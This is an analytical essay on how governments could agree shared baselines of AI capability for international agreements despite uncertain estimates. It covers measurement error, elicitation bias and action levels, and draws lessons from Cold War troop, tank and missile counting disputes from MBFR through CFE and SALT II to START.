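# Shared assessments of AI capability for international agreements when each party's estimates are uncertain

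## What a shared baseline is and why estimates differ

Governments that want to limit advanced artificial intelligence, or to warn one another about it, first have to agree on some numbers. Suppose two governments accept, in principle, a rule that applies to any AI model that can complete 60 percent of an agreed set of computer-intrusion tasks without human help. The first government thinks its rival's best model can complete about 45 percent. The rival, which has run the model itself, estimates 58 percent. They also disagree about the first government's models. Until they resolve these differences, neither can tell whom the rule will bind next year or how much it gives up by signing.

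A *baseline* is the set of figures that parties to an agreement accept as the starting point for limits, reports and later comparison. A *national estimate* is a government's own judgement of a quantity, based on its tests, intelligence or public evidence. A *declaration* is a figure that a party formally states about itself under an agreement. Negotiators can build a baseline from declarations, national estimates or both, but the figures become a baseline only once the other side accepts them.

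The baseline determines what each party has agreed to do. If the parties promise to go no further than today's best system, they need to know how capable that system is before the promise has any definite meaning. A fixed threshold depends less on the baseline. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a study of how the United States and China might check each other's compliance with a bilateral deal, looks at risks from systems above some capability threshold, regardless of what other models can do. Negotiators could write a rule based on such a threshold without knowing how capable anyone's models are. They would be unwise to sign it without that knowledge, since one side might find on the first day that several of its models were already above the threshold.

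A shared baseline also lets governments measure later change. Without one, if the rival's model scores 70 a year later, it has gained 25 points by one government's starting figure and 12 by the other's, and the two will disagree about how fast the rival is advancing. A declared baseline also gives inspectors a specific claim to test against records, hardware and fresh measurements. If nothing has been declared, they can report what they saw but have no basis for calling it a discrepancy.

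*The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* (Wagman, 2026) argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) makes the milder claim that a shared picture of the facts was a precondition for progress on climate change, biodiversity and radiation risks, though it does not guarantee cooperation. Some agreements don't need a capability estimate. For a hotline on AI incidents, the technology-policy analyst Paul Triolo said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the US and China would have to agree on a threshold for notifying each other. That threshold would apply to events that have already happened, whereas a capability rule has to cover what a model could do, perhaps before anyone has seen it do so.

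### Four sources of disagreement

Sometimes the parties use different definitions. In September 2026 Washington and Beijing announced the same talks under two names, "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in the White House text and "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). So far the difference is only in wording, because a US executive order from that month defines "super intelligence" as whatever "artificial intelligence" covers. In *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI*, Bello (2026) objects that the term already meant systems smarter than humans in all areas, and that once it covers every AI system it can no longer mark the point where closer checks begin.

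Estimates can also seem to conflict because they measure different things. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China remains close enough in AI to believe it can catch up. Both men may be right, since a country can trail by years in making chips and by much less in the models it trains. Bessent also gave no range or probability, so his estimate would be hard to use in a treaty even for chips.

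Even with one definition, two measurements of the same thing rarely match. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Seismic Verification of Nuclear Testing Treaties* (1988), written for the US Congress, compares this to taking the day's temperature from many thermometers in several places. The readings differ a little with the instrument, its position and the person reading it, and they cluster around a middle value. This scatter is called *random error*, and averaging reduces it. AI tests also have a lot of random error. A model can succeed at a task on one run and fail it on the next, because most models choose their words partly by chance. The choice of tasks adds more error, because any list is only a sample of the tasks that matter. On a test of 150 independent tasks, a model whose true success rate is 60 percent will score between about 52 and 68 percent in 19 runs out of 20.

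That gives the test an *error margin* (the range around an estimate that should hold the true value with a stated probability) of about 8 points either way at 95 percent. At 50 percent, the margin for the same test is less than 3 points, so a margin without its probability is of little use to a negotiator. The Office of Technology Assessment points out that using 95 percent is only a convention.

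*Bias* pushes every estimate the same way and does not shrink with more measurements. In the thermometer example, it is a zero marked in the wrong place, so the readings scatter around the wrong number. In AI testing, an obvious possible source is weak *elicitation*. Elicitation is the effort testers put into getting a model's best performance, through prompts, tools, time and computing budget. A government that allows the model one attempt at each task and no software tools may score it ten points lower than the developer does every time, and repeating the test a hundred times will reduce the scatter but not that gap. Nuclear testing raised a similar problem, in a long dispute over how to estimate the size of an explosion from seismic signals. The dispute ended in mutual understanding only after what the US National Academies describe as extensive, close cooperation.

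The Office of Technology Assessment observes that many errors that look random turn out to be systematic, or biases, once somebody understands the cause, and analysts who cannot separate several biases often treat them as a wider margin of random error. This is a fair way to admit ignorance, but it hides how much of the margin the parties could remove by calibration, which means correcting the method against cases whose true value they know.

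Parties also make *deliberate misstatements*, either by declaring something false or by omitting something, and the two call for different checks. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) separates confirming that a state's declared uses of large-scale computing were as claimed from confirming that it has no undeclared ones, such as a hidden data centre. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* allows for the possibility that states will spend billions of dollars to defeat the checks. Whether a party gains by understating or overstating its capability depends on the rule. A party that must report every model scoring above 60 percent gains by understating scores, but one that has promised to improve by no more than a tenth on today's level gains by overstating that level.

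People can misstate the error margin as well as the estimate. Van der Vink and Paine, in their account of how the United States and the Soviet Union renegotiated two nuclear-test treaties in the 1980s, argue that opponents of a test ban misrepresented the uncertainties in US monitoring and then portrayed them as a fatal flaw. With AI, dishonesty may be hard to tell from carelessness, because a developer who tests half-heartedly and declares the low score has still reported a real test result.

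### False alarms and missed violations

Measurement errors can make a compliant party appear to be over the limit (a *false alarm*) or a party over the limit appear compliant (a *missed violation*). *Alternative interpretations of TTBT (Threshold Test-Ban Treaty) monitoring effectiveness*, a report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, suggests that the probabilities of these two errors are perhaps the best description of how well a monitoring system works. Analysts have to calculate these probabilities because nobody can observe them directly, and the report says the calculations were never simple or wholly uncontroversial.

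The parties can change both probabilities by choosing the *action level*, the measured value at which a party raises a question or calls for an inspection. It may lie above or below the legal limit. The Office of Technology Assessment gives the example of a 55 mph speed limit. Police officers do not ticket a driver when the radar reads 58.7, because speedometers and radar are both slightly off, but above 65 they no longer doubt that the driver broke the limit. By the same reasoning, a measurement must lie above a treaty's limit to be clear evidence of a violation. A party that only wants to ask a question can set a lower action level, provided that the other side does not take the question as an accusation.

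Under the 60 percent rule, results from the 150-task test scatter by about 4 points, meaning that two results in three fall within 4 points of the true success rate. Suppose one country has a model with a true rate of 56, which complies with the rule, and another has a model at 68, which violates it. If the parties set the action level at 60, the compliant model will set off a false alarm about 16 times in 100, and the violating model will slip through about 2 times in 100. If they raise the action level to 64, the compliant model will set off a false alarm about 2 times in 100, and the violating model will slip through about 16 times. Because the two models' possible results on the test overlap, any action level will produce some errors. Raising it reduces false alarms but lets more violations through, and lowering it does the reverse.

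Only better measurement reduces both kinds of error. Four times as many tasks would halve the scatter, and with the action level at 62, each kind of error would fall from about 7 in 100 to about 1 in 700. But adding tasks reduces only random error. If weak elicitation takes 6 points off every score, the violating model averages 62. With the action level at 64, inspectors will then miss the violation 69 times in 100 with the short test and 84 times in 100 with the long one, because the extra data reduces the scatter around an average that is too low.

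The Office of Technology Assessment argues that a government considering cheating cannot exploit random error, because it cannot predict whether the next measurement will be too high or too low, and each further violation raises the chance that at least one will measure clearly over the limit. But the government can exploit a bias that it knows runs in its favour, and an AI developer that has learned how the other government runs its tests may well know of one.

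The parties can use statistics to quantify the tradeoffs between the options here, but choosing the action level also takes judgment. Each side has to weigh the value of the agreement against the harm a violation would do to it, and guess how the other side weighs the same things. When the two sides understand each other poorly, the Office of Technology Assessment expects the worried side to demand stricter checks than are needed to deter cheating.

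### Why AI capability resists counting

An observer with enough access and time could count every missile, but evaluators have to infer AI capability from tests, and the inference can be wrong even when the test result is sound. Baker and colleagues caution that a state might confirm beyond doubt that a rival's model scores below a set limit on a risk test, and still need a separate analysis of whether the rule setting that limit addresses the danger that prompted it.

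Test results are also better evidence of what a model can do than of what it can't. Completing an intrusion task shows that a model has the ability, but a model may fail either because it lacks the ability or because the tester gave it a poor prompt, too little time or the wrong tools. So a score is closer to a lower bound than to a midpoint, although it may be too high if the test questions were in the model's training data. Unlike a missile count, this lower bound rises whenever somebody finds a better way to use the same model. A score therefore means little unless the parties also record how much effort went into getting it.

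A shared baseline can also go out of date quickly. Pouget and colleagues write that the points of scientific agreement and disagreement about AI keep shifting. They contrast this with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where representatives of 195 governments approve each summary line by line and the process typically takes five to seven years. The best AI models change within months, so a baseline that took even one year to negotiate would probably describe systems that their developers had already replaced.

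Access may be the worst of these difficulties. Bello notes that the most capable models are often unreleased, and a foreign government cannot test a model it has no access to. It can test an open-weight model, one whose parameters the developer has published, as often as it likes. If one country's developers publish their best models and the other's withhold theirs, the two governments start with very different error margins, and the better-informed government has less reason to negotiate away its advantage.

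A government also may not know what its own companies have. Pouget and colleagues wrote in 2024 that nobody systematically collected or published information on current capabilities, and that private firms closely guarded much of the relevant data. In 2026, Triolo advised Washington and Beijing that each would first need a domestic system requiring its major companies to report serious incidents. Unlike a defence ministry counting its own missiles, a government that had to declare its country's AI capability would have to start by asking companies for the information.

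No known agreement between states contains a joint baseline of AI capability. The US–China arrangement of September 2026 provides for an exchange of views and an incident channel, which was not yet operational in mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). The nearest precedents come from arms control, where parties disagreed over troops and tanks in Europe, missiles in the treaties from SALT II to New START, the yields of nuclear tests, and quantities of nuclear material. AI also has three partial cases from 2024 to 2026: rival estimates of the gap between US and Chinese models, reporting thresholds based on training compute (the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), and tests that several governments ran together.

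## Troop and tank counts in Europe, from 1973 to the CFE Treaty

On 30 October 1973, twelve members of NATO, the Western military alliance, and seven members of the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact opened talks in Vienna on Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR). The aim was to reduce the armies facing each other in Central Europe, in an area covering West Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, Luxembourg, East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia. The talks ended in 1989 without an agreement, and for most of that time the two alliances could not settle how many soldiers the East had in the area.

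NATO proposed that both alliances reduce their forces to a common ceiling of about 700,000 ground troops, or 900,000 with air forces. *Negotiating European Security* (Brady 1981) gives each side's starting figures. In November 1973 the West estimated that the Pact had 925,000 ground troops in the area and NATO 777,000. The East offered no figures until June 1976, when it declared 805,000 ground troops and 182,300 air force personnel as of 1 January 1976. Western estimates for the same date were more than 150,000 higher for ground troops and 17,700 higher for air forces.

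The gap mattered because the ceiling was fixed, so the size of each side's cut depended on its starting count. By its own count, NATO would have to remove about 91,000 ground troops. The East would have to remove more than 260,000 on Western figures, nearly three times as many as NATO, but only 105,000 on its own figures, slightly more than NATO.

At first the East did not want a common ceiling. It claimed that the two sides were already equal and proposed that each cut its forces by about 17 percent. If the West's 1973 estimates were right, such cuts would have left the Pact with about 768,000 ground troops and NATO with 645,000, and a treaty would have made the Eastern lead permanent. Each side's figures supported the kind of cut it already wanted, which is a reason to be wary of both sets but doesn't show that either was false.

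The size of the Eastern lead also depended on what one counted. In a briefing on Central Europe, the CIA (1976) credited the Pact with only about 20 percent more men than NATO, but more than twice as many divisions (58 to 25) and tanks (18,400 to 9,000).

### Who counted as a soldier

Brady suggests that the gap may have come from different *counting rules*, the conventions for what to count and how. The West counted everyone in an army uniform as ground forces, while the East counted everyone doing a job that ground forces normally do. The two rules can differ on, say, the crew of an anti-aircraft missile battery, who may wear army uniform in one country and air force uniform in another.

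US analysts had noticed the difficulty before the East tabled anything. In December 1973 the CIA and the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency wrote a joint memorandum on Pact manpower, which the CIA later released with its *Estimates of Soviet Medium and Heavy Tanks in Active Units* (1974). Poland and Czechoslovakia each ran national air defence as a separate command, and the US count split the personnel of these commands, putting 41,600 in the ground forces and 29,300 in the air forces. The analysts admitted they had little good intelligence to support such divisions. Sorting people by function would have lowered the Pact's ground total from 927,000 to 886,000, and the analysts thought the East would understand that method better. They guessed that Eastern negotiators had not complained about the existing categories because these tended to encourage undercounting of Pact manpower.

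Reclassifying 41,600 people from army to air force cannot be the whole explanation, because it would account for little more than a quarter of the gap in ground force figures. It also would not change the combined total for the two services, and the Eastern and Western combined totals differed by roughly 170,000. Either the East left out people whom the West counted, or some of the figures were wrong.

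Border guards and internal security troops do not explain the gap, because the West had left them out of its count too. The 1973 memorandum put these forces at 120,000 to 175,000 East Europeans in the area, some of them equipped with tanks. A working paper by NATO (1975) confirms that the alliance had excluded them from its Vienna totals, although they were due to fight under military command in a war. If the West had included them, the gap would have roughly doubled.

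### How the West built its estimates

Western analysts had no single source for the size of the Soviet army. Bird and Bird's *CIA Analysis of the Warsaw Pact Forces* describes how a joint team estimated it in 1963 from partial evidence. Military attachés formed a general impression of the barracks they saw. Observers in East Germany could roughly count the soldiers in a small unit when it moved. Defectors knew about the units they had served in. Satellite photographs showed for the first time that most of the divisions existed, and documents from Oleg Penkovskiy, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, explained how the army planned to bring its units to full strength in wartime. The team concluded with high confidence that the Soviet Union had 115 to 135 divisions, but accepted that the number could be as low as 100 or as high as 150.

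By the 1970s, analysts did much of this work by identifying a unit, deciding its type and crediting it with the standard strength for that type. The 1974 memorandum credited each tank regiment with 95 tanks and each motorised rifle regiment with 40, so a tank division with three tank regiments and one motorised rifle regiment came to 325. NATO estimated the number of Eastern soldiers in the same way, from agreed tables of how each kind of unit was organised. It compared these estimates with figures for its own side that were mostly counts of the people on the books, including those on leave or in hospital.

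Multiplying the number of divisions by a standard strength can bias the total. If the standard strength is wrong for a type of division, the error is repeated for every division of that type, and finding more of them on satellite photographs won't correct it. Analysts looked for such errors. The CIA (1972) presented evidence that all Polish and Czechoslovak divisions were well below their wartime strength, although NATO still assumed that most East European divisions facing its central region were ready for combat. In May 1974 the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency raised their estimate of Soviet tanks in the area by about 500. They had previously assumed that only some Soviet divisions there had received extra tanks, but now believed that nearly all had.

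The largest revision concerned air forces. In December 1973 the two agencies raised their estimate of Pact air personnel from 112,000 to about 202,000, while the ground estimate rose by only 2,000. They attributed the change to new information and to having begun to count the support staff behind the flying units. Neither reason concerned bargaining, although the agencies were working in support of the Vienna talks. West Germany had recently disclosed its own estimate of 180,000. The East finally declared its air forces in 1976, giving a figure of 182,300. Even by the Pact's own later figure, the US had been underestimating Pact air personnel by about 70,000 until late 1973.

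In 1973 the agencies judged their Soviet total to be within 10 percent of the truth and their overall figures within 15 percent, but they gave no probability. For ground troops, those margins were 46,000 Soviet and about 70,000 East European soldiers, or 116,000 if both estimates erred in the same direction. An overestimate within those margins could therefore account for around three quarters of the gap that opened in 1976. The figures that Brady reports from Vienna have no margins of error.

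Better evidence did not always reduce the uncertainty. The CIA's *Assessed Manpower of Warsaw Pact Forces in the NATO Guidelines Area, 1983* (1984) put the Pact at 992,000 ground and 246,000 air personnel. Analysts had cut their figure for Soviet divisions by 11,800 after finding that at least some divisions with an enlarged structure had not received more men. They added most of that number back after reassessing Soviet military administration offices and rear services, including the staff of shops, officers' clubs, sports teams and bands. They warned that they might have counted some of these people twice or included civilians, and that their estimates of Soviet forces were less certain than the year before.

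Only about half of the 992,000 ground troops belonged to divisions. The rest served in units such as headquarters, schools, depots and construction units, where satellite photographs helped least and where counting by uniform and counting by function would be most likely to give different totals. The 150,000 disputed soldiers are therefore likely to have been in this group.

It is harder to assess whether the East concealed troops. The historian Christoph Bluth, who used East German military archives opened after the Cold War, finds that the East tried to preserve its military advantages in the talks while limiting West German forces. That gave it a motive to declare too few troops, but it does not show that the 805,000 figure was false. Bluth also cites Pact documents from around 1987 whose figures differed considerably, including one that gave NATO a 1.5-fold superiority in combat-ready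 units, so Eastern officials may not have had one true count to conceal.

### Data first or reductions first

The West held that the parties had to agree on the data before making any reductions, because they needed a starting figure to calculate each side's cuts and monitor the limits afterwards. The East answered that the two sides were already about equal in strength, so they could cut now and end up equal. It regarded the data discrepancy as a Western way to delay serious discussion.

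Both sides tried to get round the dispute. In March 1978 they exchanged more detailed figures, which showed that their counts differed most for Soviet and Polish forces. That June the East accepted the common ceiling of 700,000, but only if the West accepted the Eastern figures for Pact forces, which would have kept the East's cut at 105,000.

In December 1979 the West proposed a much smaller first step, in which the US would withdraw 13,000 soldiers and the Soviet Union 30,000. The parties would need to agree only on data for US and Soviet ground troops. This left six of the seven NATO armies and three of the four Pact armies out of the first count, but it still included the Soviet army, where the disagreement was among the worst. When the two alliances updated their figures in June 1980, they still differed by about 150,000 on the size of the Pact's forces. In November the East proposed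 that both alliances freeze their forces for three years on the basis of the data already submitted. By Western estimates, the Pact already had over 150,000 more men than a freeze at its declared level would have allowed.

The West also asked for figures for each division, to find out where the two sides' counts differed. The East objected that these would reveal how it organised its forces, and that the West could not promise they would resolve anything. The objection was fair, because the East would have given up military information for only a chance of an agreement. The East might have found the request more attractive if the West had said in advance which result would settle the dispute.

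Agreed data might not have produced a treaty. According to Brady, neither alliance came to Vienna with a strategy for reaching one. The East took part in exchange for a separate European security conference that it wanted. The US government used the talks to resist pressure in the Senate to bring American troops home without any Soviet concession. The sides also disagreed over whether West Germany's army should have its own limit. The dispute about numbers gave both sides a respectable reason to delay an agreement.

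### The rival counts of 1988 and 1989

As MBFR came to its end, the two alliances were preparing new talks on a much larger area, from the Atlantic to the Ural Mountains. In November 1988 NATO published its estimates of both sides' forces there, and on 30 January 1989 the Warsaw Pact published its own. Nash (1989), in *We Say/They Say*, set them next to each other for readers of *Air Force Magazine*:

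| | Pact forces, NATO's count | Pact forces, Pact's count | NATO forces, NATO's count | NATO forces, Pact's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 51,500 | 59,470 | 16,424 | 30,690 |
| Artillery | 43,400 | 71,560 | 14,458 | 57,060 |
| Combat aircraft | 8,250 | 7,876 | 3,977 | 7,130 |
| Troops | 3,090,000 | 3,573,100 | 2,213,593 | 3,660,200 |

The Warsaw Pact reported having more tanks and far more artillery than NATO had attributed to it. The two sides disagreed more sharply about NATO's forces. The Pact counted nearly twice as many NATO tanks as NATO did, and almost four times as many artillery pieces.

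Much of the difference between the NATO and Warsaw Pact counts came from definitions. The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data* explains that NATO counted artillery of 100 millimetres and above, while the Pact started at 75 millimetres, and that NATO had a great many guns between those sizes. The Pact also counted light tanks, which NATO left out. The Pact's troop figures included navies and air forces, and NATO had about twice as many sailors in and around Europe. The article attributes the difference in troop numbers mainly, but not entirely, to the inclusion of naval and air forces.

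The Los Angeles Times' *NATO Report Cites East Bloc Superiority* reports that NATO had also excluded stored weapons, saying it could not count the Warsaw Pact's. US officials complained that the Pact had counted American ground and air units with missions outside Europe as part of NATO's forces, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sees Massaging of Numbers in Warsaw Pact Data*.

Declarations that both alliances made in November 1990, under agreed definitions, allow a rough check of their earlier figures. A history of the CFE Treaty hosted by the Federation of American Scientists lists the declarations by country. NATO members declared 25,091 tanks, including 7,133 in Germany, which had just absorbed East Germany. The other members declared 17,958, more than NATO had claimed for the whole alliance two years earlier. NATO's published figure was therefore too low as a count of all its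 tanks, most likely because it left out stored weapons. The Pact's error over NATO's artillery was much larger. It had estimated 57,060 guns, but NATO members, including Germany, declared 20,620.

Later declarations are fairly consistent with the two published counts of the Pact's own tanks. The Soviet Union reported that it had 41,580 tanks in the area in July 1988, and its five remaining allies declared 12,497 in 1990. The total, about 54,000 without East Germany's tanks, lies between the two published figures.

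### What the CFE Treaty did differently

The Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Data on Conventional Forces May Ease Talks* reported that US officials judged the Pact's figures to be "in the right ballpark" but expected the counting rules to make these talks harder than those on nuclear missiles. NATO wanted both sides to reduce their tanks to 95 percent of NATO's current level. The Pact would have had to give up 44 tanks for each NATO tank on NATO's figures, and 20 on its own. Although these ratios differed widely, the Pact's total cut would have been about 36,000 tanks by NATO's count and 30,000 by its own. That was a far smaller disagreement than the one in Vienna, where the larger cut was two and a half times the smaller.

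Both sides had also tired of arguing about starting figures. Soviet Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze said in January 1989 that "figures should not become an obstacle to politics". A European diplomat told the Los Angeles Times that NATO had once wanted a statistical baseline for such negotiations but now cared more about limits and how to verify them.

Twenty-two states signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE) in Paris on 19 November 1990. It allowed each alliance 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces, 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, 6,800 combat aircraft and 2,000 attack helicopters between the Atlantic and the Urals, with separate limits for smaller zones. It did not limit troops or cover navies. The parties agreed on definitions and ceilings first and exchanged official figures for their holdings at the end. In March 1990, a British minister told Parliament that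 he could not yet give the precise Soviet share of Warsaw Pact forces, because the parties would formally exchange figures based on the agreed definitions only at signature (Hansard, 1990).

MBFR had also offered a common ceiling from the beginning, but in the 1970s the West had no dependable way to check whether the East had reached it. The East insisted that *national technical means*, a state's own remote monitoring, such as by satellite, were sufficient, but satellites are poor at counting soldiers. Without a way to verify the final 700,000, the West's best safeguard was to watch a known number of soldiers leave, which required an agreed starting figure.

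The CFE Treaty let inspectors visit the sites each state declared and demand to see other places through challenge inspections. A state that declared too few tanks would have fewer to destroy, but it would have to hide the surplus for as long as the treaty lasted. A false starting figure was now a risk for the state that gave it, and the other side no longer had to resolve doubts about the figure before signing. This arrangement suited limits on equipment better than limits on troops. A US official said that equipment was easier to verify and that weapons are what capture and hold ground.

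### The dispute over the Soviet declaration

On 18 November 1990, the day before the CFE Treaty was signed, delegates exchanged books of data in Vienna's Hofburg Palace. The Soviet figures caused an uproar within days, and US officials told President Bush that 20,000 to 40,000 weapons seemed to be missing.

Between July 1988 and November 1990, the number of Soviet tanks in the treaty area fell from 41,580 to 20,694, artillery from 42,400 to 13,828, and armoured combat vehicles from 57,800 to 29,348, a drop of 55 percent overall. Most of the tanks removed, nearly 17,000, had gone to Soviet Asia, as US officials confirmed in the Los Angeles Times' *Fewer Warsaw Pact Weapons to Be Destroyed* (1990) a week before the treaty was signed. Soviet diplomats said that their country had destroyed, converted or exported more than 4,000 others. Together, the two figures account for almost exactly the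 fall in tanks.

Moscow had disclosed much of this in advance, when Shevardnadze described the transfers in a letter to the US secretary of state, James Baker, on 13 October. In January 1991, according to FAS, US intelligence reduced its estimate of the unexplained discrepancy to between 2,000 and 3,000 items, about 3 or 4 percent of what Moscow had declared. By comparison, the gap in Vienna had been about 19 percent of the Eastern figure.

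The move was lawful, and it reduced the number of tanks the Soviet Union had to dispose of under treaty supervision, because the treaty counted what each state held in the area at signature. The Soviet Union's eventual limit there was 13,150 tanks. It would have had to dispose of about 28,400 to reach that limit from its 1988 holdings, but only about 7,500 from its 1990 holdings. A British minister conceded in Hansard (1991) that the transfers were not illegal, but he worried about a stockpile just outside the area. Any agreement that counts holdings at signature gives the parties a reason to rearrange them beforehand, and agreeing on the ceilings first does not prevent this.

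The remaining dispute was about a counting rule. The Soviet Union had reassigned three army divisions to its naval infantry and coastal defence forces and argued that their weapons no longer counted because the treaty did not cover navies. It also excluded armoured vehicles belonging to its nuclear missile troops. According to the official US view in the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Statements*, carried by FAS, the first Soviet declaration left out more than 6,000 of these items, and the corrected version of February 1991 still omitted almost 5,500. All 21 other signatories rejected the Soviet reading of the treaty.

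Western officials disagreed about the motive. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that many at the Pentagon called it "plain old chiseling", while others thought the Soviet general staff was making a point about navies, which the treaty excluded at American insistence. The US negotiator, James Woolsey, told the Soviet defence minister that Washington would accept the claim "over my dead body", and Bush held the treaty back from the Senate.

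The chief of the Soviet general staff visited Washington in May 1991 and broke the deadlock, and on 14 June the signatories adopted a settlement in Vienna. The Soviet Union kept the weapons in its naval units but promised to eliminate the same number elsewhere: 933 tanks, 1,725 armoured combat vehicles and 1,080 artillery pieces. It could meet part of this obligation by converting 753 armoured carriers into a type that the treaty did not limit, mainly by taking out the seats on one side and welding in ammunition racks. The missile troops could keep up to 1,701 armoured carriers outside the ceiling. Moscow also made a separate political pledge to destroy or convert at least 6,000 tanks, 1,500 armoured vehicles and 7,000 artillery pieces beyond the Urals, in a way that satellites could observe.

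The drafters let both sides keep their interpretations by referring to the disputed weapons as equipment "in the Treaty-limited categories", a phrase they invented to avoid saying whether the treaty limited them. They were more exact about numbers. Moscow was to eliminate half of the 933 tanks inside the treaty area, and US lawyers pointed out that this came to 466.5. The Soviet negotiators thought it absurd to destroy half a tank and agreed to 467.

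Several US senators objected to the settlement. In a statement that FAS reproduces, they said that the Soviet data were false and that some officials now proposed to use them as the treaty's baseline. The Senate nevertheless approved the treaty by 90 votes to 4 in November 1991, according to the encyclopedia entry *Conventional Forces in Europe Treaty*. The Jamestown Foundation's *A Treaty That Ended the Cold War in Europe* reports that Moscow eventually denounced the treaty.

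## Declared missile numbers from SALT II to New START

On 18 June 1979, US President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed a treaty in Vienna limiting long-range nuclear weapons. Their governments had negotiated it since 1972 in the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT II). Unlike the negotiators at the troop talks, then in their sixth year in the same city, they had agreed on the starting numbers. The treaty came with a data base, reproduced by FAS (1979), that listed each side's forces in ten categories.

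Most of the categories counted launchers rather than missiles. A launcher was usually an underground silo for an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) or a submarine tube for a submarine-launched ballistic missile (SLBM). Silos and submarines were far easier to spot by satellite than stored missiles. The parties separately listed launchers for missiles with MIRVs, multiple warheads that can each strike a different target.

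| | US, Nov 1978 | US, June 1979 | Soviet, Nov 1978 | Soviet, June 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | 1,054 | 1,054 | 1,398 | 1,398 |
| of which for MIRVed missiles | 550 | 550 | 576 | 608 |
| SLBM launchers | 656 | 656 | 950 | 950 |
| of which for MIRVed missiles | 496 | 496 | 128 | 144 |
| Heavy bombers | 574 | 573 | 156 | 156 |
| of which with long-range cruise missiles | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
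| Total launchers and bombers | 2,284 | 2,283 | 2,504 | 2,504 |

The other four categories added nothing because all the ICBM launchers were fixed and neither side had any ballistic missiles on aircraft. The two governments agreed on the November figures, so each accepted the other's numbers. For the June figures, each signed a declaration covering only its own forces.

The treaty would have limited each side to 2,400 launchers and bombers at first and 2,250 by the end of 1981. On the June figures, the Soviet Union would have had to give up 254 to reach the lower limit, and the United States 33. The parties had agreed on the numbers partly by leaving out a new Soviet bomber, which the Americans called the Backfire, after arguing for years over whether it was a heavy bomber. Brezhnev confirmed to Carter that the Soviet Union would build no more than 30 Backfires a year.

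A Soviet declaration of this kind was new. In the first SALT agreement, in 1972, the two governments froze their land-based launchers without writing down how many either side had, and American negotiators worked from American estimates of Soviet forces. The Soviet government treated such figures as military secrets. In the troop talks, the East gave no numbers until 1976.

According to the official history of the treaty that FAS carries, the US government wanted the data base of declared numbers so that both sides would apply the treaty in the same way, and it neither needed nor relied on the Soviet figures to check compliance. If Moscow had declared 576 launchers for MIRVed missiles when American analysts counted 620, the two sides would have learned before signing that they were sorting launchers differently. *Principal Findings by the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence* cautioned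 that US reconnaissance could not give absolute certainty and had sometimes led to underestimates of how fast the Soviet Union was deploying weapons.

The parties gave the job of updating the data base to the Standing Consultative Commission, a US–Soviet body that had existed since 1972. The SALT II treaty text (1979) required each side to notify the other of changes in all ten categories at every regular session, and to report at least twice a year on weapons it had dismantled or destroyed. Either side could also use the commission to ask about ambiguous activity. The updates would have mattered because the numbers changed quickly. In the seven and a half months between the two sets of figures, the Soviet Union added 48 launchers for MIRVed missiles without changing its total.

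SALT II never entered into force. Carter asked the Senate to postpone its debate in January 1980, after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Both governments said they would observe the treaty's limits anyway, but President Reagan abandoned them in 1986, saying the Soviet Union had not complied. In a 1985 letter to Reagan, kept in the CIA file *SS-20 Production Estimate* (1988), Senator Jesse Helms listed the treaty's data base among the Soviet deceptions that the agency was reportedly refusing to acknowledge.

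### Counting rules

Satellite photographs of a silo do not show how many warheads the missile inside carries, so the SALT II negotiators agreed to count missiles by type. Once either side had flight-tested a missile with two or more independently targetable warheads, every missile of that type counted as MIRVed, even if the type had also flown with a single warhead. Once a launcher had contained or fired a MIRVed missile, all launchers of that type counted as MIRVed too. At two Soviet missile fields, Derazhnya and Pervomaysk, silos for single-warhead and MIRVed missiles looked alike, so the negotiators agreed to count every ICBM launcher there as MIRVed.

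Suppose a country has 200 silos of one type and puts MIRVed missiles in only 140 of them. Under the rule, all 200 count toward its limit. This overstates the number of MIRVed missiles by 60, but both sides can reach the same figure from satellite photographs and records of flight tests, and neither has to trust the other about what is in a particular silo. A counting rule is in effect a bias that the parties have agreed on. Because both know its direction, and often its size, they can allow for it when they set the limit, which they could not do if only one of them had noticed it.

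A party that thought a rule treated it unfairly could sometimes get an exception for certain equipment by making that equipment visibly different. The Soviet Union used 31 Myasishchev aircraft, a type the treaty classed as heavy bombers, as refuelling tankers. It promised to alter them within six months of the treaty's entry into force so that an observer could tell they could not do a bomber's job.

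START I, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, went further by attributing a number of warheads to each missile and bomber, and it limited each side to 6,000 attributed warheads. For existing missile types, the parties wrote the number into a shared database. For a new type, they would use the largest number of warheads it had carried in a flight test, and a test release without a warhead still counted as one. START I also set a minimum for many new types. This was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight (the weight it can deliver), divided by the weight of the lightest warhead tested on it and rounded down. If a missile could deliver 2,000 kilograms and had flown with 150-kilogram warheads, the parties would count at least five, even if it had never carried more than three. The minimum prevented a country from testing a large missile with a small load so that it could add uncounted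 warheads later.

Bombers were harder to count because ground crews can change their loads quickly. Paul Nitze, a senior US arms-control adviser, said in a December 1987 speech that the Soviet Union had accepted an American proposal to count each bomber of a given type as a fixed number of warheads, regardless of what it could carry or was carrying. Under the final treaty, an American bomber with long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as ten warheads and a Soviet one as eight. These numbers applied to up to 150 American and 180 Soviet aircraft. A bomber armed only with other nuclear weapons counted as one warhead.

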